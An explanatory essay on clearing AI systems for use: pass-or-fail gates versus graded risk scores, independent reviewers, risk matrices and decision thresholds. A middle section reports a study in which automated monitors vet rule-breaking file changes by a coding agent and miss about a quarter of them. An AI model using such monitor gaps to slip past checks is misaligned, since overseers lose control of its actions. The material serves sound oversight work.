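# Pass-or-fail clearance or graded risk scores for releasing AI systems, and whether the reviewer should be independent of the owner

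## What is being decided when an AI system is cleared for use?

Clearance is a formal decision that lets people use a particular AI system for a stated purpose. Hospitals, banks, police forces and public agencies face this decision whenever they want to give an AI system work in which mistakes do serious harm. People disagree about whether the result should be a pass or fail or a graded rating of risk, and about whether the person responsible for the system should also be the one who clears it.

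Suppose a public agency that pays benefits to 100,000 people wants an AI system, built around a language model, that reads and sorts applications and case files and can stop a payment when the recipient no longer seems to qualify. The system could shorten the queue and reduce the number of payments made in error, but if it works badly, people will lose their rent money, and some of them won't know how to appeal.

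The agency is invented, but Amsterdam ran a very similar project. Its Smart Check model used 15 data points to label welfare applications as worth investigating or not. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model only advised, and employees checked each label and made the final decision. The system in the example, by contrast, can stop payments by itself.

### Result, judgement and decision

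Suppose the agency's testers run the system on 300 past files of people who were entitled to their benefits, and it stops none of their payments.

Interpreting that count requires judgement. A system that wrongly stops 1% of payments would still get through 300 such files without an error about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Even that claim assumes that the old files resemble those the system will process, and it fails if, say, the old files include hardly anyone with irregular earnings.

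If the system reviews everyone once a year, 1% could mean 1,000 people wrongly cut off. Whether the agency may run that risk depends on things that aren't in the 300 files: how quickly it can restore a payment, how often caseworkers make the same mistake, what the law allows and what a shorter queue is worth.

Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026), a method for connecting tests of AI systems to decisions about their use, records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision separately so that nobody can present one as another. Srivastava has not tested whether the method improves decisions. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report on how US agencies regulate toxic chemicals, had already drawn a similar distinction between risk assessment, which uses the facts to describe a danger to health, and risk management, which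 weighs possible responses along with engineering, social, economic and political concerns. The report attributed some of the bitterness over chemical regulation to confusion between the policy choices made within an assessment and the choices about how to respond. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that adopt AI agents, also considers the law. It requires technical justification, legal and organisational permission, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk before deployment. None of these establishes the others.

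Amsterdam's model for flagging applications did well in early tests but poorly in a live pilot. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw followed the project, and the Pulitzer Center carries their account. After the city corrected a first version that was biased against migrants, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, and in internal testing it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the 2023 pilot, on nearly 1,600 live applications, the model flagged more people, although the city had wanted it to flag fewer. It was no better than a caseworker at finding the cases that deserved scrutiny, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

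The team concluded that the city could not definitely say the model did not discriminate, but did not think this was necessarily a reason to scrap it and wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, decided to stop. He later explained that he would have found such a biased pilot very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it. The two sides differed over how much doubt a city may impose on people who apply for welfare, and the pilot data had no bearing on that question. Neither side seems to have misread the numbers. The digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart raised an objection that no pilot could have met. He doubted that a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do.

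Stopping also had a downside, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose wrongful flags, by the city's own analysis, also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," said Berkers, a data scientist who has since left the city's employment. An authority can therefore err by clearing a system it should have refused (a false clearance) or by refusing one it should have cleared (a false refusal).

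### Who does what

The accountable owner is the named person who answers for the system and its results. In the example, she is the agency's director of benefits, who asked for the system, pays for it out of her budget and will have to explain herself if it cuts off the wrong people. The assessor tests the system and produces the evidence. Here, that is a testing team in the agency's technology department. The reviewing authority is the person or body that grants or refuses clearance, here a board of three officials who report to the head of the agency and not to the director. The board doesn't have to run any tests itself. It reads the testers' findings, considers whether the evidence supports the claims, and decides whether to sign.

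Other arrangements are common. The director could sit on the board, or she could sign alone, with no board. Amsterdam came close to the latter. Groot Wassink ran the department that wanted Smart Check, and he also ended it. One city councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council about the system rather than asking it to vote.

The director and the board may use either a clearance gate or a graded risk score. A clearance gate is a point that a system may pass only if the reviewing authority grants clearance, and there is no partial pass. A graded risk score is a number or an ordered level (62 out of 100, or "medium") that expresses how risky someone judges the system to be. The score does not permit or forbid anything by itself.

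### Every score ends in a yes or a no

At any given time, the benefits system either has the power to stop payments or doesn't. If an agency rates the system at 62 out of 100, someone must still decide whether to clear it for use. Once they write down the pass line, the score that separates clearance from refusal, the rating becomes an input to a pass-or-fail decision.

Conditional clearance, meaning permission with limits on scope, time or users, or with required safeguards, is still mostly a yes-or-no decision. For example, the board might let the system sort applications but require a caseworker to approve every stopped payment. This amounts to a full yes for a smaller system and a no for the larger one. The five outcomes in Srivastava's method also divide into yes and no. "Deploy" and "restrict" permit operation, while "escalate", "remediate" and "stop" give no new permission.

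People who argue over gates and scores mostly agree that the process must end in a yes or a no. They disagree about who decides, by what rule, and whether that rule is set before the results are known. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes settling as much as possible in advance. Saparning argues that model cards (standard descriptions of a model), audits and risk frameworks describe AI systems without establishing whether a particular system may operate in a given place for a given purpose. Instead, assessors would score each system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Policy for each field and jurisdiction would set the thresholds beforehand, and a system intended for high-risk use would be denied if it fell short on any one dimension. Saparning defines the risk dimension as the probability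 and severity of harm, but the formula requires a score above the threshold, so a high risk score has to mean a safe system, and anyone who read the scale the other way round would clear the wrong systems.

At the other end, an official considers the score alongside everything else and then decides. Amsterdam's approach was closer to this. The city judged the pilot on two criteria, bias and performance compared with caseworkers, but its register entry gave no figures for either. There the city promised only to determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better for its citizens.

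An agency that hasn't written down its limit before testing can end up choosing one to fit the results. Suppose the director hopes for a wrongful-stop rate below 1%, but the testers can only vouch for 1.4%. A limit of 1.5% can then start to seem sensible. Srivastava's method prevents this for any claim that testers measure as a rate. The agency sets the highest tolerable rate before the test, and the claim counts as supported only if the upper end of the statistical uncertainty range is at or below that rate. The drawback is that a limit set early may rest on a poor guess about what testing will find, while an official with discretion can respond to surprises that the people who set the limit never imagined.

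### The thing that receives clearance

The system being cleared includes more than the language model inside it. Srivastava insists that a deployment decision concerns a configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. A model with excellent benchmark results can still be connected to a tool that moves money, with reviewers who treat the approval step as a formality. Saparning's similar definition covers the model, its data, the actions available to it, the role of humans, the controls for shutting it down, and the intended use.

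In the example, a clearance for "the model" would cover two ways the agency could connect it. The model could write a recommendation for a caseworker, who then decides, or it could have permission to change records in the payments system. Its accuracy on the 300 files would be the same in both arrangements, but a wrong answer would waste a few minutes of a caseworker's time in the first and cut off a family's income in the second.

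European law also classifies AI systems by use, so the same language model could be high-risk in one job and not in another. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance on the EU's AI Act treats a system that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, even though a human takes over from there, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A system that only works out which office should handle an application is not high-risk. A system that summarises medical reports for a case handler, who must still review the relevant information in the reports, is exempt.

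A clearance can therefore lapse without anyone deciding to withdraw it. If the supplier replaces the model, the board's evidence is about a product the agency no longer runs. Even if the software stays the same, caseworkers may stop checking carefully if the agency triples the number of stopped payments each must approve in a day, and the board relied on that human check. Srivastava addresses this by attaching to each piece of evidence a list of the components it depends on. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence and sends the authorization back for review, while a small change to a peripheral one is only recorded.

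### Two traditions, and the case for each

Pass-or-fail gates come from fields in which a regulator must approve a product before the public can use it. An aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it carries passengers, and a company needs approval before it may sell a drug. In government computing, the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards institute NIST, requires a designated official to decide whether a system may operate. Graded scores come more from management. An organisation with forty hazards and money to deal with ten keeps a risk register, a list in which staff rate each hazard for likelihood and severity, often on a five-point scale, so that managers know where to start. Lenders similarly use credit ratings to compare borrowers. People who work on AI have borrowed from both traditions, and some developers of the most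 capable models have published safety frameworks that tie releases to fixed thresholds.

The argument for a gate is that someone must refuse a system that fails it. If the benefits system is instead rated "medium-high" risk, everyone involved can note the concern and carry on without breaking a rule. A gate also prevents good results from offsetting a bad one. The system may be quick, cheap and accurate on average but still stop payments without telling recipients why. An agency that regards notice as essential will not want speed to make up for its absence. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents while they run, states the general principle that graded measures are useful for monitoring and for routing cases but cannot waive a mandatory gate.

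However, evidence comes in degrees, and a bare pass leaves out most of it. Two systems can both pass even if one makes ten times as many errors as the other, and the people who later work with them would want to know which is which. A pass can also create false confidence. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), a paper on drug regulation, objects that a binary decision treats an experimental therapy as fully vetted once it is licensed, although knowledge about it is still accumulating. The paper describes an alternative in which regulators proceed in steps, gathering data and re-evaluating as they go. An agency might likewise let the benefits system handle a few hundred cases, re-evaluate it, and then let it handle a few thousand.

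*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a scheme for recording what AI agents have the power to do, compares its own risk score with a second formula that uses different weights. The two formulas put agents in broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but assigned the same one of five labels in only 46% of cases. This is decent support for using the score to choose which agents to examine first, but not for letting a label settle permission, because the choice of formula would then decide the outcome for many systems. *AgentRiskBOM* itself recommends the score for triage and for detecting changes, not for automated certification.

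The case for an independent reviewing authority is that the director has promised the system to her superiors and must account for any delay. Even if she is honest, she may read an ambiguous result as good enough. The three board members have made no such promise. For systems that could do severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava's rules therefore require an approver who is neither the business owner nor the evaluation owner, and some evidence from outside the team that built or runs the system.

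The National Research Council advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation, though it wanted a clear conceptual line between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them, and it wanted independent scientists to review major assessments. It expected a separate organisation to produce reports more slowly and meet regulators' needs less well, and the available evidence showed no clear advantage for any one administrative structure. The agencies it studied were regulating other people's chemicals, so its objection concerns the separation of the assessor from the authority that decides, and does not address the case of a director who clears a system she commissioned.

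## What is lost when many risks are combined into one score?

Suppose the benefits agency's testers mark the system from 0 to 100 in four areas, where a higher mark means a safer system. It gets 95 each for accuracy, security and record-keeping, but 45 for telling people why their payments stopped. The board must turn these four marks into one decision, which it can do in two basic ways.

An offsetting rule lets a good result in one area make up for a bad one in another. The usual version is a weighted average. If m₁ to mₙ are the marks, w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1, and L is the pass line, the board clears the system when

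w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≥ L

Under an all-must-pass rule, each area has its own minimum, a₁ to aₙ, and failing any one of them means refusal. The board clears the system only when

m₁ ≥ a₁ and m₂ ≥ a₂ and … and mₙ ≥ aₙ

With equal weights, the four marks average 82.5. A board with a pass line of 80 clears the system, while a board that requires at least 70 in every area refuses it because it scored 45 for explaining stopped payments. That mark could drop to 35 and the system would still pass under the average.

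The agency might try to fix the average by changing the weights. To ensure that a mark below 70 for explanations always leads to refusal, even when the other marks are perfect, it would have to give that area two-thirds of the total weight. It couldn't then protect a second area in the same way, because only a third of the weight would be left. It could instead keep the weights equal and raise the pass line to 92.5, but then a system with 90 in every area would fail. Another option is to multiply the marks and take the fourth root, so that a low mark lowers the result more than it would in an average. Here that gives 78.8, just under the original pass line of 80, but a mark of 48 instead of 45 for explanations would bring the system back above it.

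It is often reasonable to let gains in one area offset losses in another. If a new version of the system takes a day longer over simple applications but a week less over an equal number of complicated ones, the agency can add up the days and call it an improvement. Risk managers call a similar practice "globally at least equivalent". An organisation may accept one risk with bad consequences if it has achieved equal or greater reductions elsewhere. But offsetting needs a common unit, and the risks of the most capable AI models may not share one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among these risks economic loss from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, erosion of trust and violations of rights. Under their safety frameworks, developers mostly judge each risk separately, with little guidance on combining them. It is still unclear whether a single unacceptable risk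 should make a whole model unacceptable.

In the benefits example, the gains and losses also fall on different people. The agency's excellent security does little for a woman whose rent money stops without explanation, but in an average, gains that mostly go to others offset her loss.

### Averages inside a single mark

Averaging can also hide a weakness within a single risk area, before the areas are combined. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, scored 18 AI models on 1,188 test items covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. They gave each model every item in several rewordings and in a simulated workplace scenario. One version of the score averages all the results, while the other averages only the lowest result for each item.

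Using the lowest of several results instead of their average lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both averaged about 72, but their lowest results were 50 and 36. Some of the drop is expected, since the lowest of several varying results is always below their average. A human checker also found that only 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the original harm, so some low results may come from items whose meaning had changed. Even so, the 14-point gap between the two models matters to an agency whose users will phrase their requests in many different ways.

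Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the scores on a public dashboard. Twenty said they understood what a score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent.

### A score that works as a gate

Saparning calls the proposal described earlier the AI Deployment Authorisation Score. Despite the name, it keeps its five marks separate, and the default for high-risk uses is an all-must-pass rule:

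min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

The letters stand for the five dimensions, with E for externality (effects on third parties) and T for auditability. Each dimension can have its own threshold τ. Saparning compares a system that fails on one dimension with an aircraft that is mechanically sound but grounded because its documents are not in order. Before scoring, there is also a check that all the required evidence is present. If any is missing, the system is refused or goes to a person for review.

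Where human safety, critical infrastructure or national security is at stake, Saparning also requires the bottom of each mark's confidence interval, a range that allows for the uncertainty of testing, to clear the minimum. Suppose the minimum for control is 75 and testers give a system 78, with a range from 69 to 87. The system would pass on the estimate alone, but it would be refused under the stricter condition because the bottom of its range is below 75.

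The scheme allows some departures from a strict gate. A policy for low-risk administrative uses may substitute a weighted average, and one for national security may rank control and auditability above all other dimensions. The scheme also allows approval with conditions, such as extra logging, a human veto or earlier reassessment, but its formula produces only approval or denial and gives no rule for when conditions are enough. The most natural reading is that a human veto changes the system under review, which must then meet the same minimums in its new form. If conditions could instead excuse a missed minimum, they would allow the kind of offsetting that the minimums are meant to prevent.

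### When the two rules agree

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Serhii Zabolotnii compared the two rules on the same evidence. The study concerns single actions by an AI coding agent, not the release of whole systems. Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases in which the agent proposes a change to a file. Of these, 87 break a rule and the other 87 are harmless actions of matching kinds. Of the rule-breaking actions, 63 call for a block and 24 for review by a person.

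Three automatic tests check each action, and each test returns 1 for an alarm or 0 for no alarm. The all-must-pass rule refuses an action if any test raises an alarm. The score rule adds up the alarms, weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and refuses the action if the total is at least 0.6. Higher scores here mean more danger, the reverse of the marks above. The weights and threshold come from an introductory example in a software company's documentation. Another of the company's guides sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

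| Rule | Let through, of 63 to block | Let through, of 24 needing review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All-must-pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The example settings failed because no single alarm could reach the threshold of 0.6, and the two alarms with the smallest weights together reached only 0.55. But Zabolotnii then tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and 30 of them gave exactly the same decisions as the all-must-pass rule. All 30 had a threshold no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25.

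With yes-or-no tests, a score rule adds up the weights of the alarms an action sets off and refuses the action if the total reaches the threshold. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one alarm is enough for refusal, while an action that sets off none scores zero and goes through. The score rule then makes the same decisions as the all-must-pass rule. If the threshold is higher than one of the weights, an action that sets off only that alarm goes through, although the all-must-pass rule would refuse it. So if each alarm sometimes sounds alone, the two rules agree on every case only when the threshold does not exceed the smallest weight.

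A weighted score can therefore copy an all-must-pass rule, but only with settings that stop a pass in one area from offsetting a failure in another. The weights then have no effect on the decision. Separate minimums for graded marks are harder to copy. As the four-area example showed, any ordinary average strict enough to refuse every system that falls below a minimum will also refuse some systems that meet them all.

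The zeros in the table overstate how well the tests work. Zabolotnii wrote both the cases and the tests, and on the first run the all-must-pass rule let through 7 of the 24 actions that needed review. The table gives the results after changes to the tests fixed those failures. For a fairer check, an AI model from OpenAI wrote 124 new cases without seeing the tests' code or the earlier cases. Of these, 79 were rule-breaking actions, and the all-must-pass rule let 35 through. The tuned score let through the same 35, and the example settings let through 78. Zabolotnii traced 19 of the 35 to faults in the set-up or to things the tests were never meant to catch. The other 16 were among 62 actions that the tests should have caught, so the tests missed about a quarter of them.

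No rule for combining results can make up for a test that is missing or fails to detect the problem. If nobody checks how the benefits system treats people with irregular earnings, the board will have no failed result to act on.

The proof holds for any set of yes-or-no tests, including tests of whole systems. The counts are harder to generalize because they describe cases that Zabolotnii and an AI model made up. Nobody knows how often real agents would do such things or how often real score rules have such bad settings.

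### The price of many tests

An all-must-pass rule also has a drawback, because each added test is another chance to refuse a sound system by mistake. Suppose a system is sound, but each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. The chance that it passes all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the board would refuse it about 40% of the time. With twenty such tests, the board would refuse it about 64% of the time.

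Real tests overlap, and when one wrongly fails a system, another may well do so for the same reason. If each of the ten tests wrongly fails 5% of sound systems, together they could refuse anywhere from 5% of them, if the errors always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. To hold the total at 5% with independent tests, the agency would need each test to err only about 0.5% of the time. It could do this by setting more lenient pass lines, which would let more unsound systems through, or by testing more thoroughly.

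Saparning's stricter condition magnifies the problem. Suppose a system's true score is 85 on all five dimensions and the minimum is 70. If the testers' estimates have a standard error of 5 points, the bottom of a 95% confidence interval is about 10 points below the estimate, so each estimate has to be at least about 80. The system would meet that requirement about 85% of the time on any one dimension, but only about 45% of the time on all five if the errors are independent. The board would therefore refuse the system more often than not, even though its true scores are 15 points above the minimum.

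An average is much less affected by this, because errors in the separate marks partly cancel out. If the board applied the same condition to the average of the five marks, it would almost never refuse this system, which is a real advantage of offsetting rules. But roughly four times as many test cases would halve the standard error, and the system would then pass all five minimums almost every time. An owner who is confident in the system can therefore pay for more testing, and shouldn't need a weaker rule.

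False refusals can do harm too. *Trust Is Not a Score* mentions delayed care, denied service and unequal access to scarce reviewers, but Zabolotnii measured none of them. In the study, the all-must-pass rule refused only 2 of the 87 harmless actions, but it had only three tests, and the harmless actions were made up. An agency that keeps adding mandatory tests to show how careful it is will eventually refuse nearly everything or start granting exceptions. A sensible limit is to make a test mandatory only if failing it would justify refusal even when everything else went well. The other results can still inform the board's judgement.

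### Ratings that put risks in the wrong order

Either rule is only as reliable as the ratings it uses. Many organisations produce these ratings with a risk matrix, a table with frequency along one side and severity along the other. Staff pick a row and column for each hazard and read off a level such as "low", "medium" or "high".

The most influential criticism is a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). It found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

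*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses the risk matrix in a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent", but the first is a medium risk because a single ounce is "negligible" in severity, while the second is a high risk because ten pounds is at least "marginal". A maintenance crew that started with the high risks would first fix the machine that loses less fuel.

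The order is wrong only if the total amount of fuel is what matters. If spilling ten pounds at once could start a fire that an ounce could not, the crew would be right to begin with the larger spill. But then the severity scale should rate fires rather than spills, and the word "high" doesn't show which harm the assessor had in mind.

Redesigning the table doesn't remove the problem. If risk is frequency times severity, the points of equal risk form a curve that slopes across the table, while the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the curves and borders can't coincide, so some equal risks must get different labels. Cox derived conditions that at least keep the highest and lowest levels apart. For a three-by-three table with three colours, only one colouring meets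 them.

The errors are worst when severe accidents are rare and mild ones common, as one would expect where people already work to prevent disasters. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the table splits each in the middle, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 gets a "medium" because its severity is in the upper half, while a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gets a "low". Yet the risk, which is frequency times severity, is 0.09 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Under these assumptions the table never puts a "medium" and a "low" in the right order, so an agency would do better to rank them at random, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such risks.

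*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) applied a risk matrix to Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix nevertheless separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, although the risks it called "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. It rated smaller risks above larger ones only after the researchers added invented data points that followed the pattern of the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. That seems right for clearing AI systems too, because a matrix can help a board notice a hazard, but its rating is poor evidence that a system should be cleared.

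### The same agent under two formulas

Ratings of AI agents have a similar weakness. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agent risk, converts a 0–100 score into risk levels, and *AgentRiskBOM* does much the same. *AgentRiskBOM* combines six inputs into its score: how independently the agent acts, how powerful its tools are, how sensitive its data is, how exposed it is to the outside world, how long its memory lasts, and how weak the controls on it are.

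The two formulas described in the previous section put the 13 agents, all open-source, in a similar order but gave seven of them different labels. For example, if one formula gave every agent eight points fewer than the other, the order would be identical, but each agent just above a boundary would drop a level.

The main formula can also hide combinations of risks. Seven of the 13 agents had both a high degree of independence and powerful tools, a combination that *AgentRiskBOM* treats as a reason to review them first. Yet only one of the 13, AutoGPT, with 71 points, was labelled "High", and none was labelled "Critical". At least six of these seven agents therefore received a milder label, presumably because of their results on the other four inputs. This does not prove that they were dangerous, but a manager who saw only the labels would not have known to review them first.

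### From severity scores to a decision tree

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Companies face more flaws than they can repair at once, and many use the score to decide which to repair first. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that too many organisations take the basic CVSS score as a measure of the risk a flaw poses to them. A severe flaw in a program that a company barely uses may matter less to it than a moderate one in its payment system.

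In response, *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree in which each answer leads to another question until the user reaches a decision. Unlike CVSS, which is a metric, SSVC is a process that produces a decision, according to Cert-IST's *SSVC* (2021).

*What is SSVC?*, a guide from CERT/CC, the group at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates responses to software flaws, sets out four questions for an organisation that uses software with a flaw. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? How easily can an attacker reach the system? Can the attacker automate the whole attack? How badly would a successful attack affect people's safety and the organisation's essential work? The answers lead to one of four instructions: "defer" (do nothing for now), "scheduled" (fix it in the normal course of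 work), "out-of-cycle" (fix it sooner than usual) or "immediate" (use all available resources, and stop normal operations if necessary).

These outcomes are still graded, so SSVC isn't a pass-or-fail gate. But each level is an action, so nobody has to work out what a score of 6.8 requires. Someone who disagrees with the result can also find which answer in the tree led to it. The tree also limits how far a low risk can offset a high one. To judge the effect on safety, the user considers physical, environmental, financial and psychological harm, among others, and takes the worst, so an absence of financial harm can't make up for a serious injury.

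People must still use judgement to answer the tree's questions, and the tree ranks flaws less finely than a number does. The guide lets organisations handle flaws with the same priority in any order. There is also little evidence that the tree leads to better decisions. Spring and colleagues described their trees as a hypothesis and invited others to test them. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* page says that the US cybersecurity agency developed its own tree in 2020 and has prioritised flaws better since, but this is the agency's opinion of its own method rather than a comparison of results.

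An AI agency could use the same approach with different questions. The assessor would record whether the benefits system can stop a payment by itself, whether the agency can restore the payment before rent is due, and whether the recipient gets an explanation, instead of rating the system "medium-high". The board would decide in advance what to do for each combination of answers.

### What scores do well

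Most of these problems arise when an organisation uses a score to grant or refuse permission. Scores also have other uses, for which a pass or fail would be a poor substitute.

A combined score can still be useful for comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and a company that adopted the best practice found among all 12 would have scored 39%. With a pass line of 50%, all 12 would have failed, and the results would not have shown which company was furthest behind or how much each could gain by copying its competitors. A ranking used only to decide which systems testers examine first can also be rough, because mixing up the ninth and eleventh systems would do little harm.

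Scores also reveal change. If the benefits system wrongly stops 0.4% of payments in January and 0.8% in June, it passes a limit of 1% both times, but the director should want to know why the rate has doubled. A combined score is less useful for this, because it can stay level while one part improves and another gets worse. *AgentRiskBOM* tested change detection by making 33 deliberate alterations to the records of its agents, such as adding tools, removing a requirement for human approval or switching off logging. Software that compared the records field by field found and correctly classified all 33. This shows only that the software can find recorded changes, but a list of those changes is more useful to a reviewer than a three-point rise in a total score.

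Finally, an agency can use a score to decide how closely to examine a system before anyone decides whether to clear it. A tool that sorts internal mail might need one tester and a short report, while a tool that can stop payments might need outside experts and a live trial. Canada's federal government uses impact levels in this way. If the score is too high, the agency wastes some effort on extra review, but a score that is too low is more serious because a dangerous system could reach the board with hardly any testing. Certain answers, such as that the system can cut off someone's income without human approval, should therefore require the fullest review whatever the total score.

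## Where should the pass line be set?

The pass lines in the previous examples, such as an average of 80 or a minimum of 70, were arbitrary. A stricter line keeps out more dangerous systems but also more useful ones, so a sensible line depends on how bad it is to release a dangerous system compared with blocking a useful one.

Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and the board doesn't know which. Releasing a safe system brings a benefit B, and releasing an unsafe one does harm H. Refusal leaves things as they are and counts as zero. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, release is worth on average

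(1 − p)B − pH

The board should release the system if this is above zero, which means that (1 − p)B > pH. Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + H), and so

p < B / (B + H)

If an unsafe system does 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good (B = 1 and H = 19), the pass line is 1/20, or 5%. If it does 99 times as much, the line is 1%. Only the ratio matters, so the board can measure both harm and good in money, or both in years of healthy life.

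The idea comes from medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces it to 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating a patient and not treating them. Withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient, so the doctor should treat that patient on weaker evidence.

*The threshold model revisited* assigns a value to each of four outcomes, for patients with and without the disease, treated and untreated. B and H are differences between these values. For an AI system, H is how much worse outcomes are with an unsafe system than without it. A benefits agency whose caseworkers already stop some payments wrongly should therefore count only the harm the system adds. If it counts all of the system's errors without subtracting the caseworkers', its pass line will be too strict.

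### When to ask for another test

The board can also postpone the decision to gather more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds that determine when a doctor should do this. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests first in between.

To apply this to a release, keep B = 1 and H = 19, and suppose a further test catches 90% of unsafe systems and passes 90% of safe ones. It costs 0.02, a fiftieth of the benefit of a safe system, and the board will release the system only if it passes. The three options are then worth:

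- Release now: (1 − p) − 19p = 1 − 20p
- Test first: 0.9(1 − p) − 0.1 × 19p − 0.02 = 0.88 − 2.8p
- Refuse now: 0

Releasing now is better than testing if 1 − 20p > 0.88 − 2.8p, which means p is below 0.12/17.2, or about 0.7%. Refusing now is better than testing if 0.88 − 2.8p < 0, which means p is above 0.88/2.8, or about 31%. Between 0.7% and 31%, the board should test.

| Probability that the system is unsafe | Release now | Test first | Refuse now |
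|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 20% | −3.00 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 40% | −7.00 | −0.24 | 0 |

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a pass lowers this to 2.7%, below the 5% line. If the chance is 40%, a pass lowers it only to 6.9%, and the board would still refuse. If the chance is 0.5%, a fail raises it only to 4.3%, and the board would still release. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how to derive the two thresholds between which a test could change the decision, using the single threshold (here 5%) and the test's accuracy.

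The cost of a test includes the delay as well as the testers' wages. As this cost rises, the middle band, where the board should test, narrows, and it disappears when the cost reaches 0.76. The band also moves with the stakes, so if H is 99 instead of 19, it runs from about 0.13% to 8.1%.

A middle band is therefore justified when the board can get more evidence at a reasonable cost. Limited permission for a doubtful system needs a different justification, such as a restriction that removes more of the harm than of the benefit. If the restriction instead halves the number of users, and both the benefit and the harm fall by half, the release is worth half of 1 − 20p. A full release is then twice as good when that value is positive, and refusal is better when it is negative.

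The calculation treats the test as pass or fail, although many tests give a graded result. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this simplification leads to too little testing, because the best cut-off for a graded test depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. For the system with a 40% chance of being unsafe, an ordinary pass, which is nine times as common among safe systems as among unsafe ones, isn't quite enough for clearance. A very high mark that is 13 times as common among safe systems would bring the chance just below 5%, but a board that sees only the word "pass" can't distinguish it from an ordinary pass.

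### How much evidence a line demands

Testers usually count failures, and their limit is then a failure rate. The 300 clean benefit files supported a limit of about 1% with 95% confidence. For any limit r, the same reasoning requires (1 − r)^n, the chance of n independent trials without a failure, to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 trials with no failures. A limit of 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero. If nothing has gone wrong in n operations, where n is above 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

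Requiring zero failures makes it hard for good systems to pass. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure gives it a better chance of passing but requires 473 trials to support the same limit, and allowing two requires 628.

A clean run also doesn't by itself give the probability that a system is unsafe, which the B/(B + H) rule requires. That probability also depends on how likely the board thought it was beforehand and on how often an unsafe system would fail. Suppose the board starts with a 20% chance that the system is unsafe, and safe systems fail 0.1% of trials. If unsafe systems fail 2% of trials, 299 clean trials reduce that chance to less than 0.1%. If they fail 0.5% of trials, the same result reduces it only to 7%, which is still above a 5% line.

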